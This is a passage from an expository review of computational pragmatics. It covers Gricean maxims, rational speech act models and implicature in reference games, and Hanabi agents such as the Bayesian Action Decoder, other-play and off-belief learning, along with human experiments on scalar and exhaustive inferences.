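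The maxim of relation and the first half of the maxim of quantity (be as informative as required) emerged in a similar way. Some early policies never reported the card, and they also earned less. The final agent worked around its small vocabulary by alternating between "left" and "bottom" when it found the card in the lower left corner.

Vogel and colleagues could not test the maxim of manner or the second half of the maxim of quantity, which is to say no more than required. DialogBot has five messages, and none is a longer or more specific version of another, so it never chooses between a brief description and a detailed one. Vogel and colleagues expected agents with a richer vocabulary to follow these maxims too.

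Chatain's analysis of signalling games showed that Gricean behaviour doesn't emerge from cooperation alone. DialogBot is truthful because it shares a reward with a partner who interprets every message literally, and it plans on that basis. If the partner took "top" to mean the bottom of the board, the policy with the highest reward would say "top" for cards at the bottom.

### Hats, glasses and the top of the map

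Because ListenerBot takes words literally, it draws no implicatures. Vogel, Potts and Jurafsky (2013), in *Implicatures and Nested Beliefs in Approximate Decentralized-POMDPs*, gave the listener a model of the speaker. They began with a reference game that has three faces:

- Face A has a moustache.
- Face B has a moustache and glasses.
- Face C has glasses and a hat.

The speaker can say only "moustache", "glasses" or "hat". Everyone with a hat also has glasses, so "hat" is stronger than "glasses" in the way that "all" is stronger than "some". The reasoning goes as follows:

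1. The literal listener L0 picks C after "hat". After "moustache" it is undecided between A and B, and after "glasses" between B and C.
2. A best-responding speaker who means C says "hat", which L0 always understands. A speaker who means A has to say "moustache". A speaker who means B can say "moustache" or "glasses", each of which succeeds half the time.
3. The next listener, L1, concludes from "glasses" that the speaker means B, since a speaker who meant C would have said "hat". If speakers who mean B choose at random between their two words, L1 gives A a probability of 2/3 after "moustache" and B a probability of 1/3.
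4. The next speaker therefore always says "glasses" for B, because L1 is sure to understand it. The listener after that takes "moustache" to mean A, and each word now picks out one face.

Vogel and colleagues report that the code is complete at step 3, which requires the speaker who means B to settle on "glasses". With random tie-breaking, completing the code takes one more round.

Vogel and colleagues then applied the idea to the map, using nine phrases: the five words above and "top left", "top right", "bottom left" and "bottom right". "Top" doesn't literally exclude the top right corner. To avoid building the implicature into the literal meanings, they calculated the meaning of "top" from every description that contained the word, including "top right".

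Vogel and colleagues' speaker finds the card and says the phrase that gives its location the highest probability. Suppose "top" spreads its probability evenly over 30 squares and "top right" over ten of these. The top right corner then has probability 1/30 under "top" and 1/10 under "top right", so the speaker says "top right" when the card is there. A listener who knows how the speaker chooses and hears "top" rules the corner out. Vogel and colleagues call this speaker literal because it doesn't model the listener, but a best-responding speaker facing a listener with no other information would make the same choice.

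They report the entropy of each phrase's distribution, which measures how much uncertainty the phrase leaves. The table converts it into the number of equally likely squares that would leave the same uncertainty:

| Phrase | Literal meaning | Listener who models the speaker | Where people used exactly this phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| "top" | 103 | 11 | 53 |
| "right" | 116 | 12 | 95 |
| "middle" | 143 | 5 | 71 |
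| "top right" | 48 | 33 | 45 |

The last column serves as the comparison because the transcripts record what people said but not how their partners understood it. The model correctly makes "top" much narrower than its literal meaning and changes "top right" little, but it narrows "top" too much. It interprets the word as if it covered about 11 squares, whereas people used it over an area equivalent to 53. A likely reason is that the model's speaker always picks the best phrase and has no penalty for extra words, while people sometimes say "top" when "top right" would be more exact.

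Vogel and colleagues left combining this listener with a speaker like DialogBot for later work. In their approximation, each level of reasoning multiplies the number of states by the size of the original state space. The card search has 256 combinations of player region and card region, so one level gives 65,536 states and two levels give almost 17 million.

Fried and colleagues note that researchers who extend pragmatic reasoning to many turns often simplify it elsewhere, for example by dropping the higher levels of reasoning about the partner. *Planning, Inference and Pragmatics in Sequential Language Games* (Khani, 2018) keeps a simple literal meaning and adds planning ahead, inference from earlier messages, and pragmatic reasoning about a simpler version of the partner. The resulting interpretations correlated with people's behaviour in 1,680 games in which two players each had private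 information.

### Why a hint in Hanabi conveys more than it states

The card game Hanabi became the standard test for such reasoning because it limits communication so severely. It is a cooperative game for two to five players. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of 2, 3 and 4, and one 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so they see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player does one of three things:

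- Give a hint, which costs one of the team's eight hint tokens. The hint names a colour or a number and points out all the cards in one teammate's hand that match it.
- Discard a card, which recovers a token.
- Play a card. If it is the next one for its colour, it joins the stack. Otherwise the team loses one of its three lives.

Completing a stack also recovers a token. The game ends when the team completes all five stacks, loses its third life, or finishes one last round after the deck runs out. The score is the number of cards played, up to 25. Under the published rules, a team that loses all its lives scores 0, but some researchers let it keep its points. *The Convention Gap* (2026) calls these the strict and partial scores.

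*The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019), which proposed Hanabi as a benchmark, reports that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game. That is too few to tell players both the colour and the number of all 25 cards they need to play, so good players rely on what a hint implies.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla take turns in that order, and Ben holds a red 1 that he could play and a yellow 1 that he could not. Ann could point out both 1s, but she tells him only which card is red. Ben doesn't know its number, but he can infer that he should play it, because Ann would otherwise have had little reason to mention it. He may also suspect that one of his other cards is a 1 he can't play, since that would explain why Ann named the colour instead of the number. The rules make every hint true, so hints always satisfy Grice's maxim of quality. Ben's inference relies on relevance and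 on what Ann could have said instead.

Experienced players go further with a move called the finesse. Ann tells Carla which of her cards is a 2. It is the red 2, which Carla can't play yet because nobody has played a red 1. But a white 2 would be playable, so Carla is likely to assume she has that. Ben sees the red 2 and wonders why Ann would invite such a mistake. The best explanation is that Ben holds the red 1, probably as his newest card. He plays it, and Carla then plays her 2 successfully. She was wrong about its colour, but by her turn she was right that she could play it. Ann has used one token to get two cards played.

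Bard and colleagues observe that even beginners at Hanabi start to signal playable cards in their first game, and confidently play cards they can only partly identify. They appear to do this by reasoning about intentions, since they have had no chance to learn a code. According to *Implicature in Interaction* (2025), Liang and colleagues found that artificial Hanabi agents with implicature-like strategies can also coordinate better and appear more human-like.

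### The Bayesian Action Decoder

A Hanabi player who reasons about a partner's beliefs faces the regress of the Dec-POMDP, because the partner is reasoning about the player's beliefs too. Foerster, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this regress with a public belief, which assigns a probability to every possible set of hidden cards using only what all players can see, such as hints, discards and played cards. Every player can calculate the same public belief, so nobody has to estimate anyone else's.

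An agent that acted only on the public belief would ignore the cards it sees in its partner's hand. The Bayesian Action Decoder (BAD) therefore chooses a rule instead of a single action. The rule, which all the agents know, assigns an action to every hand the acting player might see. The acting player looks at its partner's hand and takes the action the rule assigns to it. The other agents then infer which hands would have led to that action.

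Suppose there is a probability of 1/4 that Ben's newest card is playable. The current rule is that Ann hints "red" if the card is playable and discards one of her own cards if it isn't. Ben can then be certain that the card is playable if she hints "red" and that it isn't if she discards, although in the second case she has told him nothing about his hand.

This is the same calculation as L1's:

- RSA: L1(state | message) ∝ S1(message | state) × P(state)
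- BAD: new belief(hand | action) ∝ (1 if the rule gives this action for this hand, otherwise 0) × old belief(hand)

The hand replaces the state, the action replaces the message, and the rule replaces S1. Since the rule allows only one action for each hand, it resembles the best-responding speaker of IBR more than the probabilistic speaker of RSA.

A hint's literal content still matters, because it rules out every card that doesn't fit. To work out what a hidden card is, the agents take each card it could be and multiply the number of copies not yet played or discarded, 1 or 0 depending on whether the card fits the hints, and the probability that the partner would have acted as it did if this were the card. Two players can hold about 6.2 × 10^13 combinations of hands at the start, so BAD keeps separate probabilities for each hidden card and estimates the partner's probability of acting as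 it did by sampling 3,000 hands in training and 20,000 in the final tests. Keeping the probabilities separate is an approximation, because one player's hand affects what the other can hold.

Foerster and colleagues measured how well the beliefs predicted the hidden cards. About 40% of the information came from conventions, and the rest from literal hints and card counting. In one easily recognised convention, after one agent hinted "red" or "yellow", the other played its newest card next in more than 80% of cases. Players know least about a newly drawn card, so this convention uses a single hint efficiently.

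This convention does not follow from the literal meaning of "red", since Hanabi treats all colours alike and "green" or "blue" would have served as well. In RSA, the listener predicts what the speaker would do from literal meanings and the assumption that the speaker is rational, so it can interpret a stranger. BAD's agents can predict what the speaker would do because they trained together and share the policy and the random numbers that select each rule. If Ann followed a different rule, Ben would make the same calculation and reach a false conclusion. This matters little in self-play, but Bard and colleagues found that learned agents were unreliable with unfamiliar partners.

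### Inference without an explicit belief

BAD needs hand-written knowledge of how the game works and a lot of computation. In *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hu and Foerster (2019) let a neural network with memory learn to interpret actions without calculating the belief explicitly. Their method, SAD, addresses the problem that reinforcement learning agents sometimes have to act at random during training to discover better moves, and these random actions reveal little about what the agent has seen.

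Suppose the partner would choose a certain action only in a situation with a prior probability of 1 in 50. If it always followed its policy, seeing the action would make that situation certain. If it picks one of 20 actions at random a tenth of the time, Bayes' rule gives a probability of only about 79%. This randomness weakens the inference much as a low alpha weakens an implicature.

SAD agents therefore choose two actions on each turn of training: the one they play, which may be random, and the one they consider best. Their partners see both. After training, the agents stop exploring, so the two actions are the same and the agents need no extra channel. Averaged over 13 training runs, SAD raised the five-player score from 21.18 to 22.06 compared with the same learner without the extra input, but it made no significant difference with three players.

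Later agents have overtaken both methods. The table gives average strict scores in self-play, with the share of perfect games in brackets:

| Agent | How it handles hidden cards during play | Two players | Five players |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAD, Foerster and colleagues | Calculates a public belief | 23.92 (59%) | Not tested |
| SAD, Hu and Foerster | Network with a memory | 24.08 (56%) | 23.01 (14%) |
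| Ataraxos, Sokota and colleagues | Samples hidden cards and searches | 24.65 (78%) | 24.41 (58%) |
| Field-Time Transformer, Fan and Farina | One network pass per move | 24.78 (85%) | 24.86 (89%) |

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) notes that methods that build on public information need more computation as the amount of hidden information grows. Its system, Ataraxos, trains a separate network on self-play games to generate plausible versions of what the player can't see. Before each move, it plays out the candidate actions from many of these versions and adjusts its policy based on the results. This search raised the share of perfect five-player games from 27% to 58%, so explicit reasoning at run time still added a lot to the learned policy.

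A better network has since made up for the lack of search. *Field-Time Transformers* (Fan and Farina, 2026) reports the highest scores so far for every number of players, including 24.96 with three players and 24.95 with four. Earlier networks compressed the whole history of a game into one summary. The new network follows each colour and each number separately over time and then relates them. In two-player games it played perfectly 84.7% of the time, compared with 73.2% for a network of the older type that used the same computation per move and had over ten times as many parameters.

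Fan and Farina also trained a version that could see what the hints had revealed about each card but not the order of the hints and plays. It did better than the older type of network but worse than the full version, as one would expect if players communicate through the timing of their hints as well as the content. Language models have not come close to these scores. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) found that the best models it tested, o3 and Grok 3 mini, performed about as well as the lower quartile of human players.

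## Telling an inferred meaning from an agreed convention

Agents that play Hanabi with copies of themselves now score close to the maximum, but their scores don't show how they get from a hint to its meaning. The same uncertainty applies to a listener that takes "some" to mean "not all". It may be reasoning about the speaker, or it may be following a habit, because "some" almost always meant "not all" in its training. Both kinds of listener give the same answers as long as the speakers, words and situations stay the same as in training.

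A listener that infers meaning and one that follows a convention respond differently when the situation changes. Suppose a school's report form offers only two boxes, "none passed" and "some passed". A head teacher whose students all passed has to tick "some". The listener that reasons about the speaker can take this into account the first time it sees the form, while the one that follows a convention keeps concluding "not all" until it has seen enough counterexamples. The two also differ when a question needs only a rough answer, or when a new partner uses the words differently.

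### Four tests

The definitions of the two listeners suggest four tests. Suppose both listeners give "some but not all" a probability of 17/18 after hearing "some", as L1 does at alpha = 4.

- Remove "all" from the available messages and tell the listener. A speaker now has to say "some" in both states, so the inferring listener falls back to 1/2. The habitual listener stays at 17/18.
- Tell the listener that the speaker has seen only two of the three students' results. The inferring listener should now treat "two passed" and "all three passed" as equally likely, as with Laura's letters. The habitual listener still favours "not all".
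- Add "in fact, all of them did". The inferring listener becomes certain that all passed, because "some" never excluded it. A listener for whom "some" simply means "some but not all" faces a contradiction. If its habits are softer, at 99 to 1 for "not all" after "some" and 99 to 1 against it after "all", and it treats the two as separate evidence, it ends at 1/2.
- Swap the partner for one that trained separately. The inferring listener should do about as well as before if the newcomer uses words with the same literal meanings and tries to be informative. The habitual listener does well only if the newcomer happens to share its habit.

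An agent can pass any of these tests by habit if its training covered the changed situation. For example, an agent that trained both with and without "all" may have learned a separate response for each. Success with a new partner is the weakest evidence of inference, because a whole population can share a habit. A listener that does infer meaning can also fail this test if the new partner's words have different literal meanings.

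Goodman and Stuhlmüller ran the partial-knowledge test on people, using Laura's letters. For learned agents, only partner swapping has become a standard test, and high accuracy in a reference game can't replace the other tests. Yuan and colleagues' student learned to pick the blue sphere after "blue" because the teacher would have called the blue cone "cone". To find out whether the student still relies on that reason, one would have to remove the word "cone" and see whether the student becomes undecided between the two objects.

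### Swapping partners

Researchers usually test this with cross-play, in which they train several agents separately with the same method and then pair them. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) reports cross-play results for 12 Hanabi agents trained by SAD. The agents averaged 23.97 points when paired with themselves but 2.52 when paired with each other. In one pair, an agent hinted a particular colour to get its partner to discard the partner's first card, but the partner played its second card instead.

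"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination illustrates why agents trained by self-play can fail with unfamiliar partners. In its example game, two strangers each choose one of ten levers and win only if they choose the same one. Nine levers pay 1 point and the tenth pays 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine, but two agents that trained separately will pick the same one only about a ninth of the time, for an average of 0.11. The lever that pays 0.9 is the only one that two agents can agree on without having met.

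In other-play, the designer lists the relabellings that leave the game unchanged, such as swapping the colours in Hanabi, and the agent trains with a copy of itself that sees the game under a random relabelling. A code in which yellow means "play your newest card" then fails, because the partner may see yellow as blue. Other-play cannot swap "some" and "all", because they are true in different states. But if an agent's symbols have no literal meaning, other-play can relabel them all, and no code works.

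Other-play raised SAD's cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32. Adding an extra training task, predicting whether each card is playable, raised it to 22.07. Hu and colleagues asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, even though the self-play agent scored 23.99 with itself. Other-play does not prevent every convention. One other-play agent used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colours are relabelled.

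Good cross-play doesn't guarantee good play with other kinds of partner either. In *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners* (2020), Canaan, Togelius and colleagues trained five agents by a different method. The agents scored between 18.3 and 19.3 with one another, about the same as with themselves, but did very poorly with simple rule-based players. Separate runs of one program share much besides the rules of the game. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) examines how well such methods work when implementation details change.

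### Off-belief learning

Other-play removes conventions that depend on arbitrary labels. Off-belief learning starts with no conventions and adds inference one level at a time. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) separates two assumptions that self-play links, one about how the partner chose its past actions and one about how it will act from now on.

The method starts from a fixed policy, π0, that takes no account of what the player knows, for example one that acts at random. The agent interprets everything its partner has done as if π0 had chosen it. A hint that a card is green still shows that the card is green, because the rules make hints true, but the choice of that hint reveals nothing more. The agent also assumes that everyone will follow the new policy, π1, from now on. It therefore expects its own hints to be useful, because a partner who takes them literally can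 act on them:

- value(action) = the average future reward if everyone follows π1 from now on, over the hidden states that would be likely if π0 had chosen all past actions
- π1(action) ∝ exp(value(action) / T)

T is a temperature, and 1/T plays the same role as alpha in the RSA speaker's formula. Hu and colleagues prove that, in games where players take turns, a given π0 and T lead to exactly one π1, so agents that train separately with the same π0 and T should reach the same policy.

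To add a level, the designer uses π1 in place of π0 and trains again. In the exam game, with a small T and a reward for identifying the state, the levels correspond to the RSA ladder:

| Off-belief level | Belief in "not all" after "some" | What the speaker says if all passed | RSA counterparts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | "all", because the listener is literal | L0 and S1 |
| 2 | Close to 1 | "all" | L1 and S2 |

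The level 2 listener draws the scalar implicature because a level 1 speaker would have said "all" if all had passed. Since T is small, the result is closer to IBR than to RSA with a low alpha.

If π0 picks at random among the true messages, the listener starts from 2/3 instead of 1/2, as in RSA with alpha at 0. For the listener to start from the fully literal meaning, π0 has to choose words regardless of the state, with the rules ensuring that they are true. The same problem arises in Hanabi, where the number of legal hints depends on the partner's cards.

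Off-belief learning also differs from a simple hierarchy in which each player responds to a partner one level below. Hu and colleagues show this with a game in which Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess. The pair gains 10 points for a right guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can signal with a light bulb without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the pet, or end the game and take 1 point.

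Self-play agents learned to signal the pet with the bulb. They scored 10 with themselves but −10 with about half of the separately trained agents, which had learned the opposite code. An agent trained to respond to a random partner ended the game for 1 point, because showing the pet doesn't help someone who guesses at random. At level 1, off-belief agents removed the barrier to show the pet and scored 5 with every partner.

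In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues first trained a network to guess a player's hidden hand as if π0 had chosen all the earlier actions. At each step, the learner draws a hand from this network, simulates its own action and its partner's reply, and learns from the simulated reward. The table gives average scores in two-player games. The last column shows scores with a partner trained to imitate human games:

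| Method | With itself | With separately trained agents | With an imitator of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The SAD agents used a different network, so that row is only roughly comparable. Level 1 players can score almost 21 points with literal hints and good planning. Inferring why the partner chose a hint adds another three points, mostly at level 2.

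A trained off-belief agent still doesn't reason about its partner during a game. During training, it infers what hints mean, and afterward it follows a fixed policy. So if a game removed some of the hints that the partner could normally give, a level 2 agent would probably interpret the remaining ones as before.

### The convention gap

A drop in score after swapping partners shows that a convention exists, but not what it was. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari proposed a more direct measure for Hanabi in *The Convention Gap*. For each card played, they calculate the probability that the play would fail, using only the literal content of the hints and the cards the player can see. The gap is the average of these probabilities minus the share of plays that actually failed.

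Suppose hints have shown that a card is red or blue and has a number from 2 to 5. The next playable cards are the red 2 and the blue 4. Given the cards in view, it could be any of eight remaining copies, three of which are playable (one red 2 and two blue 4s). The literal probability of failure is therefore 5/8, or 62.5%. If players who take such risks fail only 10% of the time, the gap is 52.5 percentage points.

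The expected gap is zero if the shuffle is fair, the player uses only what the game reveals, and the partner's choices carry no information beyond their literal content. In about two million simulated plays that met these conditions, the gap was −0.01 points. *The Convention Gap* also gives the results for people and for five levels of off-belief agents:

| Players | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Gap (points) |
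|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | 1.6 |
| Level 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | 12.4 |
| Level 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | 16.9 |
| Level 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | 19.9 |
| Level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | 21.7 |
| People | 31.4% | 5.3% | 26.2 |

Agents at level 2 and above played cards that looked riskier than level 1's, judging by the literal content of the hints, but they failed less often, so they were getting information from their partners' choices. The gap doesn't show whether they got it by inference or by habit. A program with a fixed rule to play whichever card its partner had just pointed out reached a gap of 15.5 points, because its partner hinted playable cards.

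People also rely on how their partners choose hints. In games with three rule-based programs, the cards people played had a similar risk of failing with each program, between 38% and 41%, judged only by what the hints literally said. But 17.6% of plays failed with a program that chose hints according to what it wanted the person to do, compared with 34.4% with one that did not. People seem to have taken hints as advice from both. Most played only a few games, so they had little chance to notice the difference. A listener who infers meanings by assuming the partner is cooperative would make the same mistake as one who interprets hints by habit.

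### Hints about other cards

In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (October 2026), Fukushima and Puphal compared people with the off-belief agents in each kind of situation. Their human data were 9,017 plays from 425 two-player games on a public website, and they found a very similar pattern in a separate collection of 1,858 games.

People and agents were alike in common situations. When players played a card immediately after their partner hinted its colour, the gap was 40.9 points for people and 40.3 for level 5. A colour hint doesn't reveal the number, so 41% of level 5's plays of this kind should have failed, but only 0.8% did. The agents played as if they had adopted the rule that a colour hint marks a playable card, and this situation accounted for three quarters of level 5's total gap. On the conventions they share with agents, people were not significantly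 closer to level 5 than to level 2.

The large difference was in what Fukushima and Puphal call indirect reference, where a hint leads the player to play a card that the hint did not point out. After a colour hint about another card, the gap was 61.3 points for people and 13.7 for level 5. Such plays made up 2.6% of people's plays and 0.3% of level 5's. The clearest cases were 193 plays in which no hint had pointed out the card. Going by the hints' literal content, 69.6% of these should have failed, but only 5.7% did.

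These plays fit the finesse, which players on the website learn from a published guide. Fukushima and Puphal found that even pairs who were nearly strangers had a gap of 22.1 points, probably because they had learned the same system beforehand. A player can work out a finesse by asking why a partner would give such an odd hint, but these players may have been following a rule they had learned.

No level of off-belief learning learned to hint one card to get another played, and adding levels does not seem to help. A level 2 agent interprets a hint as a level 1 agent would have meant it, and a level 1 agent hints a card to convey facts about that card. Since no lower level uses a hint to get a different card played, a higher level has little reason to interpret one that way. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that a hierarchy built on a fixed starting policy may be unable to express such hints.

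Swapping partners between levels shows how fixed the learned meanings are. When level 5 played with level 1, 13.3% of the cards level 5 played immediately after a colour hint failed, compared with 0.8% when it played with a copy of itself. Level 1 also gives colour hints for cards that aren't playable, but level 5 still treated the hints as meaning that a card was playable. The pair averaged 19.33 points, less than the 21.09 that two level 1 agents scored together. Levels 2 to 5 worked well with one another.

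Fukushima and Puphal also blocked level 5 from playing a card immediately after a colour hint. The agents mostly played the same cards one turn later, and their score fell by about two points per game. They still treated the card as playable after the delay, so they had learned more than a reflex to play at once. Forbidding them to play any card for which hints had given only the colour lowered the score by almost six points.

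Copying human play doesn't reliably reproduce the rarer conventions. An agent trained to imitate 1,700 human games learned the common response to colour hints, but its gap for indirect reference after colour hints was −5.7 points. Playing with a level 5 partner may explain some of the shortfall. Researchers often use such imitators in place of human partners (as in the last column of the table of Hanabi scores), so good results with them do not show that an agent understands indirect reference.

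### How populations acquire habits

People may also follow the maxims by habit, and habits can arise without any reasoning about speakers. In *Simulating Grice*, Grim (2011) placed simple agents on a grid where coloured events, such as storms, passed over them. Each agent gained points by responding correctly to the event at its location, but only a random 10% of agents could see their event on any round. The others depended on signals from their neighbours. These signals already had meanings, and agents acted on them automatically.

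At first, agents differed in how often they signalled, how accurate their signals were, and how close the reported events were to their neighbours. After every 100 rounds, each agent copied a trait from its most successful neighbour. The population moved towards signalling whenever possible, truthfully and about nearby events, in line with the maxims of quantity, quality and relation. Speakers gained nothing directly by informing a neighbour, but informative agents spread because those with informative neighbours did well and others copied them.

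Grim then gave the storms grades from 1 to 4, with a signal for each grade. "Two" was also true of stronger storms, just as "some passed" is true when all passed. Agents gained a point for each grade they prepared for correctly and lost one for each they missed or prepared for needlessly. Speakers never lied, but at first they often understated a storm, and listeners often prepared for a stronger one than they heard about. Over a few hundred generations, both habits almost disappeared.

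These listeners act as if "two" implied "not three", but they do not represent the speaker or the other signals. If speakers lost the signal for grade 4 storms, they would have to report them as grade 3. Grim's listeners would keep preparing for grade 3 until imitation changed their habits, whereas a listener that inferred the meaning would adjust as soon as it learned that the signal was gone. Grim doubts whether the behaviour counts as implicature in the full sense.

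If such a habit is so useful, a language could simply make "some" mean "some but not all". Brochhagen, Franke and van Rooij (2018), in *Coevolution of Lexical Meaning and Pragmatic Use*, asked why this doesn't happen. In their model, each member of a population has a lexicon and either uses words literally or reasons one step about the other player. With two equally likely states and a rationality parameter of 20, their formulas give the following success rates for pairs of the same type:

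| Literal meaning of "some" | How the players use it | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Some but not all | Literally | 100% |
| Some, possibly all | With one step of reasoning | 83% |
| Some, possibly all | Literally | 62.5% |

The reasoning pair falls short of 100% because the listener reasons about a literal speaker, and so gives "some but not all" a probability of only 2/3. If success were all that mattered, the stronger meaning would win. But each generation also has to learn the language:

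new share of type i = sum over types j of (share of j × success of j × chance that a learner taught by j becomes i) / average success

A learner sees only which message a speaker used in which state. One speaker may use "some" to mean "some but not all", while another uses it to mean "at least some" and reasons pragmatically about what to say. Both say "some" when some but not all passed, and "all" when all did. The learner can hardly tell them apart, so its conclusion depends on its prior expectations. Brochhagen and colleagues assume that learners favour simpler meanings, and "at least some" is simpler than "some but not all" because it combines fewer conditions.

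The bias towards simplicity alone can favour a language in which every message has the same meaning and conveys nothing, while the need to communicate alone favours "some but not all". Together, the two pressures can preserve the weaker meaning, "some and possibly all", along with the habit of inferring "not all" from it. This result depends on how Brochhagen and colleagues measure simplicity, and they treat their measure as one convenient choice among several.

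The model's speakers always know the state, so it leaves out another advantage of the weaker meaning. If "some" meant "some but not all", Laura would have risked saying something false by using it when she had opened only two of her three letters and found checks in both.

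## Where recursive models and human speakers and listeners differ

In Frank and Goodman's reference game, people chose words much as the RSA speaker would but seldom interpreted them as the RSA listener would. Experiments on "some" and on short descriptions have found more differences between people and the model. Modellers have usually responded by adding another variable that the listener is uncertain about.

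### When the listener already expects "all"

Suppose a listener's prior probability is 0.9 for "all passed" and 0.1 for "some but not all". With alpha at 1, a speaker who knows that all passed says "some" 47% of the time, because L0 would then already give "all passed" a probability of 0.9 and the stronger word adds little. Hearing "some" therefore raises L1's probability of "some but not all" only from 0.10 to 0.19. Making the speaker more rational by raising alpha to 4 increases it only to 0.22, and alpha would have to be about 20 for the listener to reach even odds.

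Geurts had noticed that people seem to do the reverse. Marbles nearly always sink, yet "Some of the marbles sank" strongly suggests that some did not. Degen, Tessler and Goodman (2015) measured this in *Wonky worlds*. They first asked 60 people to estimate, for example, how many of 15 marbles sank when John threw them into a pool. The 90 events ranged from unlikely to nearly certain. Another 120 people gave estimates after reading the same descriptions followed by a witness's remark, such as "Some of the marbles sank". A further 120 rated how likely it was that none, up to half, more than half or all of the objects had sunk, broken and so on.

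When people strongly expect an event, RSA predicts that hearing "some" should barely change their beliefs. The literal meaning rules out only zero marbles, and competition with "all" can rule out only the case of all 15. Neither group behaved this way. The slope relating people's answers to their prior expectations would have been close to 1 if they had kept those expectations, but it was 0.18 for the number of objects and 0.06 for the probability that all were affected. Their estimates followed the prior closely when the remark was uninformative, such as "Typical," so they had not simply ignored what they knew about marbles.

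Degen and colleagues' repair adds a possibility that the situation is abnormal, or "wonky", in which case the usual expectations do not apply and every state is equally likely:

L1(state, wonky or not | message) ∝ P(state | wonky or not) × P(wonky or not) × S1(message | state, wonky or not)

The best fit used alpha = 2 and a 50% prior chance of wonkiness. In the exam example, these settings give "some but not all" a probability of 0.54 after "some", compared with 0.20 for ordinary RSA at the same alpha. Across the marble-type events, the average squared error fell from 14.53 to 2.15 for the number of objects and from 0.07 to 0.01 for the probability of "all".

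An extra parameter nearly always improves a model's fit, so a third experiment is a stronger test. Sixty people rated how normal the objects were, and Degen and colleagues compared the ratings with the model's predictions without refitting it. After "some", people judged the objects abnormal when the event was very unlikely, because any sinking was a surprise, and also, less strongly, when it was nearly certain. The model predicts this lopsided U shape.

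Degen and colleagues do not specify what is abnormal, however. The marbles may be hollow, the speaker may have odd beliefs about marbles, or the speaker may use "some" loosely. The answer affects what the listener should expect next time, since learning that the marbles are hollow doesn't help her interpret the speaker's next remark on another subject. *Irrational Speaker or Wonky World*, by He and Kaiser, covers two of these possibilities. It models a listener who revises what she takes to be common ground, one who revises her opinion of the speaker's rationality, and one who does both.

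### The sandwich and the soup

A strong prior can also lead the RSA listener to an interpretation that people don't reach. Suppose Alex is asked what she ordered for lunch and answers "the sandwich". Most people conclude that she ordered nothing else. But if people who buy the sandwich also buy the soup 90% of the time, a speaker who bought both can say "the sandwich" and rely on the listener to assume the soup. A speaker who bought only the sandwich would mislead the listener by saying that, so she has reason to say "just the sandwich". The RSA listener therefore infers from "the sandwich" that Alex probably ordered the soup too.

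Cremers, Wilcox and Spector (2022), in *Exhaustivity and anti-exhaustivity in the RSA framework*, worked out exactly when this happens. L1 raises its belief in the soup above the prior if and only if

log [P(both) / P(only the sandwich)] > cost("just the sandwich") − cost("the sandwich and the soup")

If the two longer messages cost the same, hearing "the sandwich" makes L1 more confident that the speaker also bought the soup whenever the prior for the soup is above 1/2. With a prior of 0.9, a cost of 1 for each longer message and alpha at 1, a speaker who bought both says "the sandwich" 71% of the time, and one who bought only the sandwich says it 21% of the time. L1's belief in the soup therefore rises from 0.90 to 0.97. A higher alpha makes this worse, but it eventually removes the problem with "some" and "all", because "all" is not longer than "some" and a fully rational speaker who knows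 that all passed always says "all".

Cremers and colleagues tested the prediction with a lunch menu. The price of a sandwich with soup ranged from $12, at which the soup was free, to $19, which was a dollar less than buying the two separately. Participants first used a slider to rate how likely a customer named Alex was to add soup to her sandwich, and the average rating was 0.70. One group then read what Alex had ordered and typed the answer she would give. The other group read her answer and moved a second slider, with their first one still visible.

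Of the 72 people who read that Alex had bought both the soup and the sandwich, none wrote "the sandwich". Of the 147 listeners who heard "the sandwich", 15 gave the soup a higher probability than before. Most of them had started with a low estimate, where RSA does not predict this effect and careless answers are most likely to land above the starting point. But as RSA predicts, when Alex had bought only the sandwich, people who expected her to buy the soup were somewhat more likely to say outright that she hadn't.

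The prior also affected listeners much more than in the marble experiments, with a slope of 0.49. Yet the speakers in the experiment never used "the sandwich" to mean both the sandwich and the soup. Listeners who knew this should have ruled out the soup whatever their prior, but many still gave it a substantial probability. RSA also cannot explain the speakers as reasoning about these listeners, unless "the sandwich and the soup" has a large negative cost, meaning that speakers prefer saying it regardless of what it conveys. The two groups therefore cannot both be rational and well informed about each other.

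Cremers and colleagues then fitted nine models to all the answers. The table shows five of them, scored by AIC, which measures fit with a penalty for extra parameters. Lower scores are better. In the last column, the two longer messages have equal costs, which is realistic because the answers people typed averaged 35.8 and 35.7 characters.

| Model | Costs free to vary | Equal costs |
|---|---|---|
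| RSA | 659 | 674 |
| Lexical uncertainty, any narrower meaning allowed | 653 | 671 |
| Lexical uncertainty, only the "only" reading allowed | 593 | 591 |
| Wonky worlds | 492 | 591 |
| Speaker avoids sentences with a false reading | 492 | 514 |

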